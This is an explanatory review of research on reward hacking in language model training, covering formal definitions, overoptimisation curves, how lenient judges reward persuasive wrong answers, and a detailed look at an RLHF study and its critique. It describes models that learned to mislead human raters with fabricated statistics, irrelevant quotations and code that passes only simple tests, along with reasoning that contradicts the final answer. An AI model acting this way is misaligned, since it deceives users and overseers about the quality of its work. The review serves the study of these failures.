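Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could lead optimisation astray. Their definition uses *policies*. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and for a language model it is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

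where J is the average reward a policy earns. Moving from π to π′ would then improve the score and make the result worse.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner would rank them the other way. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen is still imperfect, but it is not hackable, because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the owner.

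The proxy and the owner can rank two policies differently once the robot is able to act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns an average of 0.5 by either standard. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 from the proxy but 1 from the owner, so the policy with the higher proxy score is the one the owner rates lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include all small adjustments to some policy's probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all the policies exactly as the goal does and those that rank them all equally. This remains true when considering only policies that score well. Since training adjusts a language model's probabilities in small steps, practically any rater that makes mistakes is hackable. But if a developer chooses among a fixed number of policies, such as five finished models, some imperfect proxies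 are unhackable.

The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training would make it. Skalse and colleagues note that a policy with a low proxy score and a high true value is often no cause for concern, since a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change instead. They also describe experiments by Pan and others, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The theorem also does not distinguish good raters from bad ones, since a rater that errs on one answer in a million counts as hackable, just like one that errs on half of them.

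### Correlation under a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin with the reason people choose a proxy in the first place. In a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow, a developer might reward high average speed, because with ordinary drivers it goes with shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a *reference policy*, which for language models is usually the model before this training:

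r = average of [(proxy − mean proxy) / SD of proxy] × [(true − mean true) / SD of true], with r > 0.

SD is the standard deviation, and all averages are over the reference policy's behaviour. *Reward hacking* means that optimising such a proxy results in a lower true reward than under the reference policy.

Under this definition, the correlation may not last, because the average weights each output by how often the reference policy produces it. An output that the policy almost never produces has almost no effect on r, even if its rating is badly wrong, but training can make that output common. In the following invented example, the rater gives each kind of answer the same rating throughout.

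| Kind of answer | Rating | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 79% | 0% |
| Wrong, but claims to have checked the result | 0.9 | 1% | 90% |

Before training, the ratings correlate with correctness at 0.96. Afterwards, the correlation is −1, because only two kinds of answer are left and the wrong ones get the higher rating. The average rating rises from 0.41 to 0.89, while accuracy falls from 20% to 10%. Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on a learned reward. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but optimising the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than it started.

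Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking more strictly than some others do. If ratings rise and accuracy stays the same, the ratings have become misleading, but the true reward hasn't fallen, so their definition excludes this case. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the term for any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward. It separates hacks that exploit a flawed score from those that exploit a gap in the learning environment, such as a bug in a game. Exploiting a rater that approves wrong answers is a hack of the first kind.

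### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured how far a learner can optimise a reward model before the true reward starts to fall. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and R for the gain in true reward. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues associate α with regressional effects and β mainly with extremal ones, because normally distributed noise alone would never make the true reward fall.

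With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) ≈ 1.67, where the gain is α²/(4β) ≈ 0.83. The KL divergence there is d² ≈ 2.78 nats, and solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 2.78 gives n ≈ 43.

| Number of candidates | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

In this example, stopping at 16 candidates loses less than 4% of the best possible gain. At about 180,000 candidates the gain falls to zero, and beyond that the selected response is on average worse than a single ordinary response.

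With the same constants, the reinforcement learning curve would peak much later, at d of about 10.3, because log d grows slowly. This only illustrates the curves' shapes, since each method has its own constants. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has better support, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

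Human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard for the "true" reward in these experiments. It labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The curves therefore show what happens when a learner optimises a small model's imitation of a larger one. They don't measure any difference between the labels and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of the work. One such difference arises when human labellers choose responses that only appear to be what they want, which can happen when a wrong answer comes with a persuasive explanation.

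A response can get a high gold score without being correct. In one example, the question was what is full of holes but still holds water. The response that the proxy scored highest out of 10 was the correct answer, "A sponge", and the gold model gave it 0.48. The proxy's highest-scoring response out of 100 was about a tornado and got a gold score of −0.34. Its highest-scoring response out of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

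*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall with methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the learner's summaries. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for the overall shape than for either equation.

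### How much the preference data can support

A larger reward model isn't the only way to get a better proxy, since a developer can also collect more comparisons. Gao and colleagues saw that this helped but found no clean formula for it. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

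σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and reveal nothing about the rest. The best of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), so the data limit the gain however hard the learner optimises.

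The permitted KL divergence should grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller limit wastes information in the data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. More data also brings steeply diminishing returns, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

This limit levels off as K grows, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down, because the proxies differ. To show how much gain is achievable, Aouad and colleagues use the best possible estimate of the true reward from the comparisons, and maximising it does no harm on average. A trained reward model has its own flaws, and the formula doesn't describe the damage they do.

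Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the best gain available from up to 8,192 candidates. The √log M curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that gain when the labels followed the gold model exactly, and about 95% to 96% when they added noise. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted just as well. The researchers did no reinforcement learning, and their gold standard was again a model, so the results don't show whether labels reflect what people want.

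### When optimising an imperfect proxy helps

Developers routinely optimise imperfect proxies and often benefit. The fitted curves rise before they fall, and Skalse and colleagues remark that careful developers have usually been able to avoid reward hacking. So moderate optimisation can help, but only under certain conditions.

Optimizing slightly for a rating raises the average true reward if the two are positively correlated among responses to the same prompt. Suppose a developer multiplies the probability of each response by exp(b × rating) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The optimal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has this form. As b rises from zero, the average true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the true reward and the rating. A rater that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones doesn't help, because it gives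 every response to the same question the same rating.

Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-rated of n answers, so as n grows, its accuracy depends on how often answers at the top of the rating scale are right. Selecting by rating doesn't change how often answers with a given rating are right. More candidates therefore always help if answers with higher ratings are more often right all the way up the scale, but a large enough n lowers accuracy if the highest-rated answers are right less often than those just below them. A developer could check this with gold labels on ordinary outputs, but with n = 1,000 the selected answers come from roughly the top thousandth of ratings, so the check would need many thousands of labels.

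Even unlimited optimisation can help if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a true reward with no upper limit grows indefinitely as the KL penalty shrinks. Accuracy has an upper limit, but the earlier example with normal errors behaves similarly, with the share of right answers approaching 100%. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't independent of the true reward.

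Laidlaw and colleagues don't assume independence. They prove that if a developer optimises the proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the result is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Their penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence*, χ², which is the average over the reference policy's outputs of the squared ratio of new to old probability, minus 1. One bound that follows from their definition of a proxy is

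true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r,

with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. The square root is the most that the part of the rating unrelated to the true reward could have contributed.

In the example with three kinds of answer, suppose training stops when 30% of answers are right, 68% are plainly wrong, and 2% are wrong and include a false claim that they were checked. The share of false claims has doubled, but χ² is only 0.08, and the bound guarantees that accuracy has risen by at least 8 percentage points. The actual rise is 10 points. After the full training run, χ² is 80, and the bound permits a fall of 10 points, which is how far accuracy falls.

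A developer who sees only the ratings can't tell when to stop optimizing, because the ratings keep rising after the true reward has peaked. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

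## Why a learner can raise its explanation score without choosing better

Explanation ratings can rise even if the answers never become more accurate. For example, suppose a defence lawyer has 100 clients, 20 innocent and 80 guilty. She can't change what they did or choose whom to represent, and she earns a fee for each acquittal. At first the jury acquits 19 of the innocent clients and 52 of the guilty ones, so 28 of the 29 acquittals she could still win are for guilty clients. If she keeps the changes to her speeches that earn her more fees, she will mostly get better at defending guilty people. She doesn't have to intend this or even know which clients are guilty.

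The innocent clients correspond to right choices, the speeches to explanations and the jury to the rater. A language model has more freedom than the lawyer, because it also makes the choices and could raise its ratings by getting more of them right. The argument that it may not do so has four premises:

1. The rating is the learner's only reward.
2. Some wrong choices have explanations that the rater accepts.
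3. Moving towards those explanations is easier for the learner than learning to choose well.
4. Training is strong enough to find them.

If all four hold, the score can rise while accuracy stays where it was.

### What the rating rewards

With accuracy a, true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, the identity for the pass rate is

pass rate = f + a(t − f).

If the rater's two rates stay fixed, an extra point of accuracy raises the pass rate by the rater's discrimination, t − f points. An extra point of false-positive rate raises it by the share of wrong answers, 1 − a points, if accuracy stays fixed. The table gives the gains for raters that accept 95% of right answers.

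| Accuracy | False-positive rate | Gain from 10 points of accuracy | Gain from 10 points of false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 3 points | 8 points |
| 20% | 90% | 0.5 points | 8 points |
| 80% | 65% | 3 points | 2 points |
| 20% | 5% | 9 points | 8 points |

The first row shows the lenient rater from the earlier example, and the second shows the same rater after the learner has become more persuasive. Further gains in persuasiveness still raise the pass rate as much as before, but gains in accuracy now raise it only a sixth as much. The incentive to choose better therefore weakens as the learner gets better at persuading the rater. In the second row, even perfect accuracy would add only 4 points to the pass rate.

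A point of persuasiveness raises the score more than a point of accuracy whenever the share of wrong answers exceeds the rater's discrimination. For the rater in the first row, this happens when accuracy is below 70%. Once that rater's false-positive rate reaches 90%, accuracy must exceed 95% before a point of accuracy raises the score more. Even with the strict rater in the last row, a point of persuasiveness raises the score almost as much as a point of accuracy. These comparisons don't account for how hard each point is to gain. If a strict rater is very difficult to persuade, the learner may still do better by solving the problems.

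### How far ratings can exceed accuracy

Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t).

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. Since the false-positive rate f is at most 1 and the second term can't be negative, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. In the example, the gap is 0.52 − 0.01 = 0.51, and the maximum is 0.80. Raising the false-positive rate to 90% widens the gap to 0.71.

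Zhou compared this ceiling with the gaps in several settings where Qwen3 models judged their own answers. GSM-Plus is a variant of GSM8K, and TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K without reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B, GSM8K without reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
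| 4B, GSM-Plus with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

High accuracy limits the gap between a learner's explanation score and its accuracy, but it doesn't make the rater reliable on the remaining mistakes. On GSM-Plus, the rater accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

The bound is falsifiable, as Zhou says, when a is the learner's accuracy before training, as in the table. If a is the learner's current accuracy, the bound is true by arithmetic. The table's version assumes that accuracy won't fall during training, but it did in one of Wang's pairings. A learner with 0.5 billion parameters started at 33% accuracy, which implies a maximum gap of 67 points. After 150 steps of training against a 1-billion-parameter judge, only 2% of its answers were right and the judge accepted nearly all of them, so the gap was about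 98 points.

### If the lawyer could pick her cases

Best-of-n selection generates several answers and keeps the one rated highest. If correct answers are easier to defend, more of the selected answers should be correct. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each coding problem and judge them itself. Choosing the program it rated highest, instead of taking a single attempt, raised the share it approved from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

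A learner's ability to change its explanation without changing its choice matters because the rating may cover both, as it does when a judge has to rule on the final answer. If the rater ignored the explanation when assessing the choice, a better explanation would earn no reward. Cai and colleagues tested this by keeping the answers fixed and changing the explanations. Plausible explanations misled judges into accepting wrong answers, so the ratings didn't depend on the choice alone.

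Ratings can also change what a learner chooses. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a 2026 paper on training with language-model judges, reports that stricter reference-free judges reduced wrong answers to factual questions from 31% to 2% for one model and from 18% to 0.4% for another. The wrong answers fell because the models refused to answer more often. In one comparison, they refused 25.5% of the questions they could have answered correctly, compared with 26.6% for models trained with random rejections at the same overall refusal rate. The strict judges therefore made the models more cautious, but hardly better at recognising which answers they knew.

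This result contradicts the idea that ratings affect only explanations, since refusing is a choice and is often better than giving a wrong answer. But it doesn't show that the models learned to find more right answers. A study has to count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately to distinguish learning to refuse from learning to find more right answers.

### Checking an answer and finding one

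Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who can't factorise 91 can still multiply 7 by 13. If raters checked every answer this carefully, no explanation could lead them to accept a wrong one, and the learner could raise its score only by being right more often.

A rater may be able to check an answer and still not check it. The 4-billion-parameter judge in Zhou's experiments solved 93% of the GSM8K problems when it worked on them alone with reasoning. Zhou told it to recompute each answer independently and reject any it was unsure of, yet it accepted 72% of the trained learner's wrong answers. If it had solved the problems independently and compared results, it should have accepted no more than about 7%, its own error rate. The proposed solution must have influenced its working.

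The second premise is true if the rater accepts even one mistake, but the rater's record on ordinary mistakes may understate the problem. A better test would be to search thoroughly for persuasive explanations of answers known to be wrong. If the rater accepted none of them, the argument would fail for that rater and task. A program that recalculates every sum might pass this test, but a judge that only reads the working probably wouldn't.

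### Whether persuasion is the easier route

True answers may be easier to defend because they can be explained without mistakes, and some debate experiments support this. If so, answering correctly might be the simplest way for a learner trained only to win approval to get it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a mathematical reason for optimism. They model a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards each response according to how it compares with others to the same question. If w is the share of wrong responses, it changes at the rate

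dw/dt = −η × (D/σ) × w²(1 − w)²,

where D is the rater's discrimination, η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other factors are positive as long as the learner gives both right and wrong responses, so the direction depends only on D. If D is positive and stays positive, wrong responses eventually disappear. A rater that accepts 95% of right responses and 65% of wrong ones would slow learning but wouldn't change where it ends. Experiments on Python problems, with errors that the researchers added to the rewards, showed the predicted change of direction at zero discrimination.

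*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that random errors did little harm. When the rater rejected 5% of right answers, the best average score on unit tests was 0.892 if it accepted 5% of wrong answers and 0.878 if it accepted 50%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference is small for such a large change in the rater.

These results are a serious objection to any argument that relies only on a high false-positive rate. They don't refute the argument here, because when errors are random, a wrong answer with a 50% chance of approval has that chance however the learner explains it. A real rater's false-positive rate depends on the text, so the learner can raise it by changing the explanation. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may drift during training, in which case their equation gives only the direction at each moment.

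In the earlier example, the rater accepts 95% of right answers, 95% of polished wrong ones and 50% of clumsy wrong ones. Suppose 20% of answers are right, 27% are wrong but polished, and 53% are wrong and clumsy. Training could raise the pass rate to 95% either by removing the clumsy answers or by teaching the learner to polish them. Accuracy would rise to 43% if the clumsy answers were removed and the others stayed in proportion, but it would stay at 20% if the learner only polished them.

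Polishing explanations may well be easier than choosing better answers, because a way of writing can carry over to every question, while solving one problem often doesn't help with the next. The difference is larger on hard questions. If the learner never produces a right answer, training has none to reinforce, but it can still reinforce wrong answers that the rater approves.

A gold-reward control repeats the training with correctness as the reward, which tests the premise that the learner could have learned to choose better. If accuracy rises in the control but not under the judge, the premise holds, and training on the judge's ratings taught the learner something else. Wang trained learners in 12 pairings with judges. Averaged over repeated runs, none gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy on new problems at any stage, while acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded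 it. With gold rewards, the 1.5-billion-parameter learner gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6. The 0.5-billion-parameter learner gained 2.2 points, which is compatible with no gain. The control supports the premise for the larger learner, but the smaller one may have been unable to learn much from this training.

These figures use the answer the learner gives when it always picks the most probable next word. Accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose during training in 11 of the 12 pairings. In the four pairings Wang checked, it rose mostly because the samples became more like the learner's most probable answers. The same thing happened early in training with gold rewards.

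Training on some judges' ratings improves learners' choices. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), training on a judge's ratings improved accuracy, and the results were indistinguishable from training with the answer key. On the MATH500 problems, the learner solved 31 that it had never solved in four attempts before training and lost 15 that it had solved. Training with the answer key produced 32 gains and 12 losses, and training with random rewards produced 25 gains and 22 losses. The comparison covers a limited amount of training.

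### Whether training finds the mistakes that raters accept

A rater's weakness is harmless if the learner never produces anything that exploits it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that a learner first exploits the weakness with the highest product of two rates: how often the learner produces the flawed response and how often the judge accepts it. They studied responses that made no real attempt at the problem but that judges sometimes approved. The learner almost never wrote these on its own, so the researchers first trained it on examples. Without those examples, it exploited none of the weaknesses within 300 steps.

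Even with the examples, exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares responses to the same problem, so a response gains more from approval when few of the others are approved. On a problem the learner can usually solve, a flawed response that is approved gains little because the correct responses are approved too.

Learners already make fluent mistakes often. In the example with the lenient rater, 52 of every 100 answers are both wrong and accepted before training starts. Training can raise the explanation score by making the more convincing kinds of mistake more common, without having to discover rare behavior.

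Selecting weakly for a high score may still improve choices, because a reward model can be good enough to choose among a few answers but not among hundreds. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to choose among a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to GSM8K problems. As they increased the number of candidates, accuracy rose to 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

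If training has found the accepted mistakes, the original rater's false-positive rate on the learner's new answers will rise.

### If the speech had to decide the plea

Now suppose the lawyer must write her argument before choosing a plea, and must then enter the plea it supports. If the jury rewards only sound arguments, better arguments will also lead to better pleas. In the same way, rewarding a learner's reasoning could teach it to choose well.

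This requires the argument to determine the choice, and putting the argument first doesn't guarantee that it will. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions from law exams, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model reasoned before answering, yet the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7% to 31%. In some of these responses, the model ruled out an option and then chose it.

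Lin and colleagues' remedy was to penalize inconsistency. A separate 7-billion-parameter model identified the options that the reasoning supported, and the learner lost reward if these didn't match its final answer. This check required no legal knowledge. To make the check easier, a short first stage of training encouraged the learner to discuss the options one at a time. The full method also turned easy questions into harder ones. The table gives averages for law and medicine.

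| Training | Right answers | Consistent responses | Right and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| With harder questions | 61.1% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
| With the consistency penalty and first stage | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| Full method | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

Lin and colleagues raised the share of responses that are both right and consistent from 51.4% to 58.9%, although their abstract describes this as a gain in final accuracy. The share of right answers hardly changed, and it was lower with the consistency penalty alone. The learner also kept receiving a reward for right answers, so the study doesn't show that a model can learn to choose well from consistency by itself.

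In the law results, the full method made consistent reasoning a weaker sign of a correct answer. With ordinary training, 76.9% of right answers and 58.4% of wrong ones had consistent reasoning. With the full method, the figures were 96.5% and 91.1%. A rater that accepted every consistent response would pass 94% of responses instead of 69%, but its discrimination between right and wrong answers would fall from 18 points to 5. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to 56.4%. The explanations did become more useful in one respect, since a reader could usually tell which answer they supported.

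Weaker checkers caused further problems. Measured against a much larger model's verdicts, the 7-billion-parameter checker caught 94% of inconsistencies, a 1.5-billion-parameter checker 40%, and a 0.5-billion-parameter checker 21%. Training with the 1.5-billion-parameter checker led to simpler, more superficial reasoning that easily passed as consistent. The 7-billion-parameter checker had a similar effect when Lin and colleagues left out the first stage, and responses became much shorter. When they replaced the checker with fixed text-matching rules, the learner wrote to fit the patterns and answer accuracy fell by 11.4%.

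It is still unknown whether a reward for reasoning can teach better choices in this setting. Finding out would require training a learner on the reasoning reward alone, using gold labels only to measure its choices, and comparing the results with those of a control trained on the gold reward.

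## What optimising for human approval does to human judgement

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with most of these features in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on an automatic imitation of human approval, checked the models' choices against gold labels, and had people judge outputs from before and after the training. They also trained a control on the gold labels. The reward covered the answer and the argument together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding reasoning. But it was the first direct test of whether training for human approval makes a model more convincing to people without making it more accurate.

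### Correctness, human ratings and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. Correctness, measured by gold labels, is what the developer wants. The human rating is the judgement of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic score that approximates such judgements.

The learner is trained only on the reward, so it may find ways to score well that wouldn't fool a person. An earlier summarisation model, for instance, earned high automatic scores for barely readable text. The experiment tested whether training on a reward that imitates human judgement would also mislead people, even though the learner never received their verdicts on its outputs.

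The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The researchers reduced the four possible answers to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 picked an answer and argued for it. The researchers trained this model separately with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such passages. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter prompts and compare two models' responses.

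The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote the programs, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, which averaged 34. In a pilot study, people checking such programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests each, so the training reward was 1 for passing the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's, and 0.49 between correctness and people's verdicts.

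Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had 3 minutes for each question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had 10 minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests. Raters judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset, didn't know which model had produced an output, and never saw the same question twice. They earned more money for correct verdicts. A rater who was unsure was counted as not approving the output.

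| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings, and the first two rows show how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. A rater errs either by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one, so if correctness stays the same, the increase in approved wrong answers is half the sum of the rise in approval and the rise in the raters' error rate. For programming, that increase is about 14 in every 100 programs, which accounts for practically all the new approvals. With the general reward on the reading task, wrong answers account for 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise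 in approval. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points while approvals of right answers fell by 4.8.

After that last training run, the raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-way choice, which is worse than chance. If half the answers were right, their discrimination fell from about 14 points to −17, meaning they approved wrong answers more often than right ones. With the general reward, it fell from about 18 points to 4.

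### How solid the human results are

The false-positive rates come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model's mistakes were not on harder questions. About 100 questions in each setting met that condition. If the verdicts were independent, the increases would be roughly three standard errors, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the training, so the increases were not due to a few gullible raters. However, the programming result comes from only ten people.

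The raters were probably more careful than average. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and dropped ten after a practice phase, mainly for low accuracy or for agreeing with the model too readily. They also dropped ten of the 20 programmers, some for cheating or carelessness. The remaining raters tried at least as hard on the trained models' outputs as on the untrained ones. The readers used their full 3 minutes on both, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

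Time is a more serious limitation. At a typical reading speed, raters could read perhaps a fifth of the passage in 3 minutes, so they had to search it for support or trust the argument. They were already wrong more than 40% of the time before the training. People with an hour per question might resist the trained model's arguments much better, but the experiment didn't compare time limits or skill levels. Its conditions may still resemble paid annotation, where people seldom have an hour for each answer.

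### What made the wrong answers convincing

Both the untrained and the trained reading models made up evidence, but the trained one's was more persuasive. One question asked about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. Both models wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The untrained model argued vaguely that publishers might attract more authors. The trained one quoted figures of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American one, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. A rater agreed with the answer, citing the statistics. Even genuine figures would barely support it, because they concern whole economies and not publishers' income.

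Other arguments quoted real but irrelevant lines from the passage, which makes checking harder because a rater who looks for the quotation will find it. Training also removed many of the model's contradictions. On one question, the untrained model defended one answer at length and then switched to the other, and the rater noticed. As in the experiments on ordinary explanations, people caught contradictions more readily than false premises. The trained model's errors in reasoning were usually subtler, such as a mistaken claim about cause.

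Wrong programs became harder to catch for a similar reason. One passed all four of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, and the rater was completely confident in it. Raters often looked first for lines likely to crash on unusual inputs. In a problem about a cinema clerk giving change, the untrained model's program used the item two places back in a list, which fails near the start of the list, and the rater spotted the line. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious fault and passed all five of the rater's tests.

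The trained model's faulty programs were also less readable, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely more on tests. Raters tried simple inputs, and training rewarded programs that worked on them. This could all happen without the model representing what raters believe.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect the wrong programs. A similar probe used by other researchers had reached an AUC of 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when its input contained a trigger. Even an improved version of that probe did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. Probes that detect planted deception may therefore not detect errors that training has made hard to see.

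### Training on correctness instead

For the gold-reward control, people judged the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had under the reward that imitated human approval. On the reading task, the gold reward did not improve the arguments, and raters often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure".

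Training for approval raised approval but not accuracy. In the control, training for accuracy made the models more accurate, with little or no gain in approval. The control counts against two other explanations of the main result, that the models couldn't improve at the task and that any further training would have made their outputs more convincing. It also shows that a developer who had only human approval to go by would have chosen the less accurate of the two models.

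The slight rise in approval is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If the raters' discrimination is 18 points, 10 more right answers in every 100 add fewer than two approvals, even when the arguments are as convincing as before. A fall in approval while accuracy rises is stronger evidence because, as long as discrimination is positive, it can happen only if raters become less willing to approve right answers, wrong answers or both. That fits their reaction to the unpersuasive arguments.

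### What the reward model and the learner could see

The reading results depend on a set-up that made choosing well very difficult. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model was given the passage during training, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Each could reward an argument that sounded right but couldn't check it against the text.

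The learner didn't see most of the passage either, because the program cut it to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened ones in the training set contained too little information to settle the question. When they reran the original code with the general reward, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Before this training, the model had already chosen B 88.5% of the time.

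Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the learner and the reward model. Llama 2 couldn't take in such long texts, so they switched the learner to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the learner reason before answering, and told the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the passage. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. When they kept the new learner and instructions but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the text.

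They say there was no reward hacking even in this last run, using a strict definition that requires accuracy to fall. But the original study claimed to find the same pattern in people's verdicts, a rising score with flat accuracy, so this run doesn't contradict it. The run with the full passages does, because there the learner raised its reward by getting more questions right.

In a statement that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the passage out deliberately, to imitate human raters who don't have time to check a long article. They also argued that shortened inputs are common in practice because many companies can't afford to train on long texts. The critics answer that the paper mentioned neither point, and that the earlier study its design came from gave judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. A commenter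 on the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, adds that other researchers often cite Wen and colleagues' study as a natural example of the problem.

The critics are right that the result isn't representative of ordinary RLHF. The shortened passages nearly guaranteed that the learner would find it easier to persuade than to choose the right answer. But accuracy rose in the gold-reward control, so the learner could find some right answers in the shortened passages, unless that run used longer ones. The arguments had also developed to satisfy a reward model that didn't have the passage, yet they misled human raters who could consult it, though only for 3 minutes.

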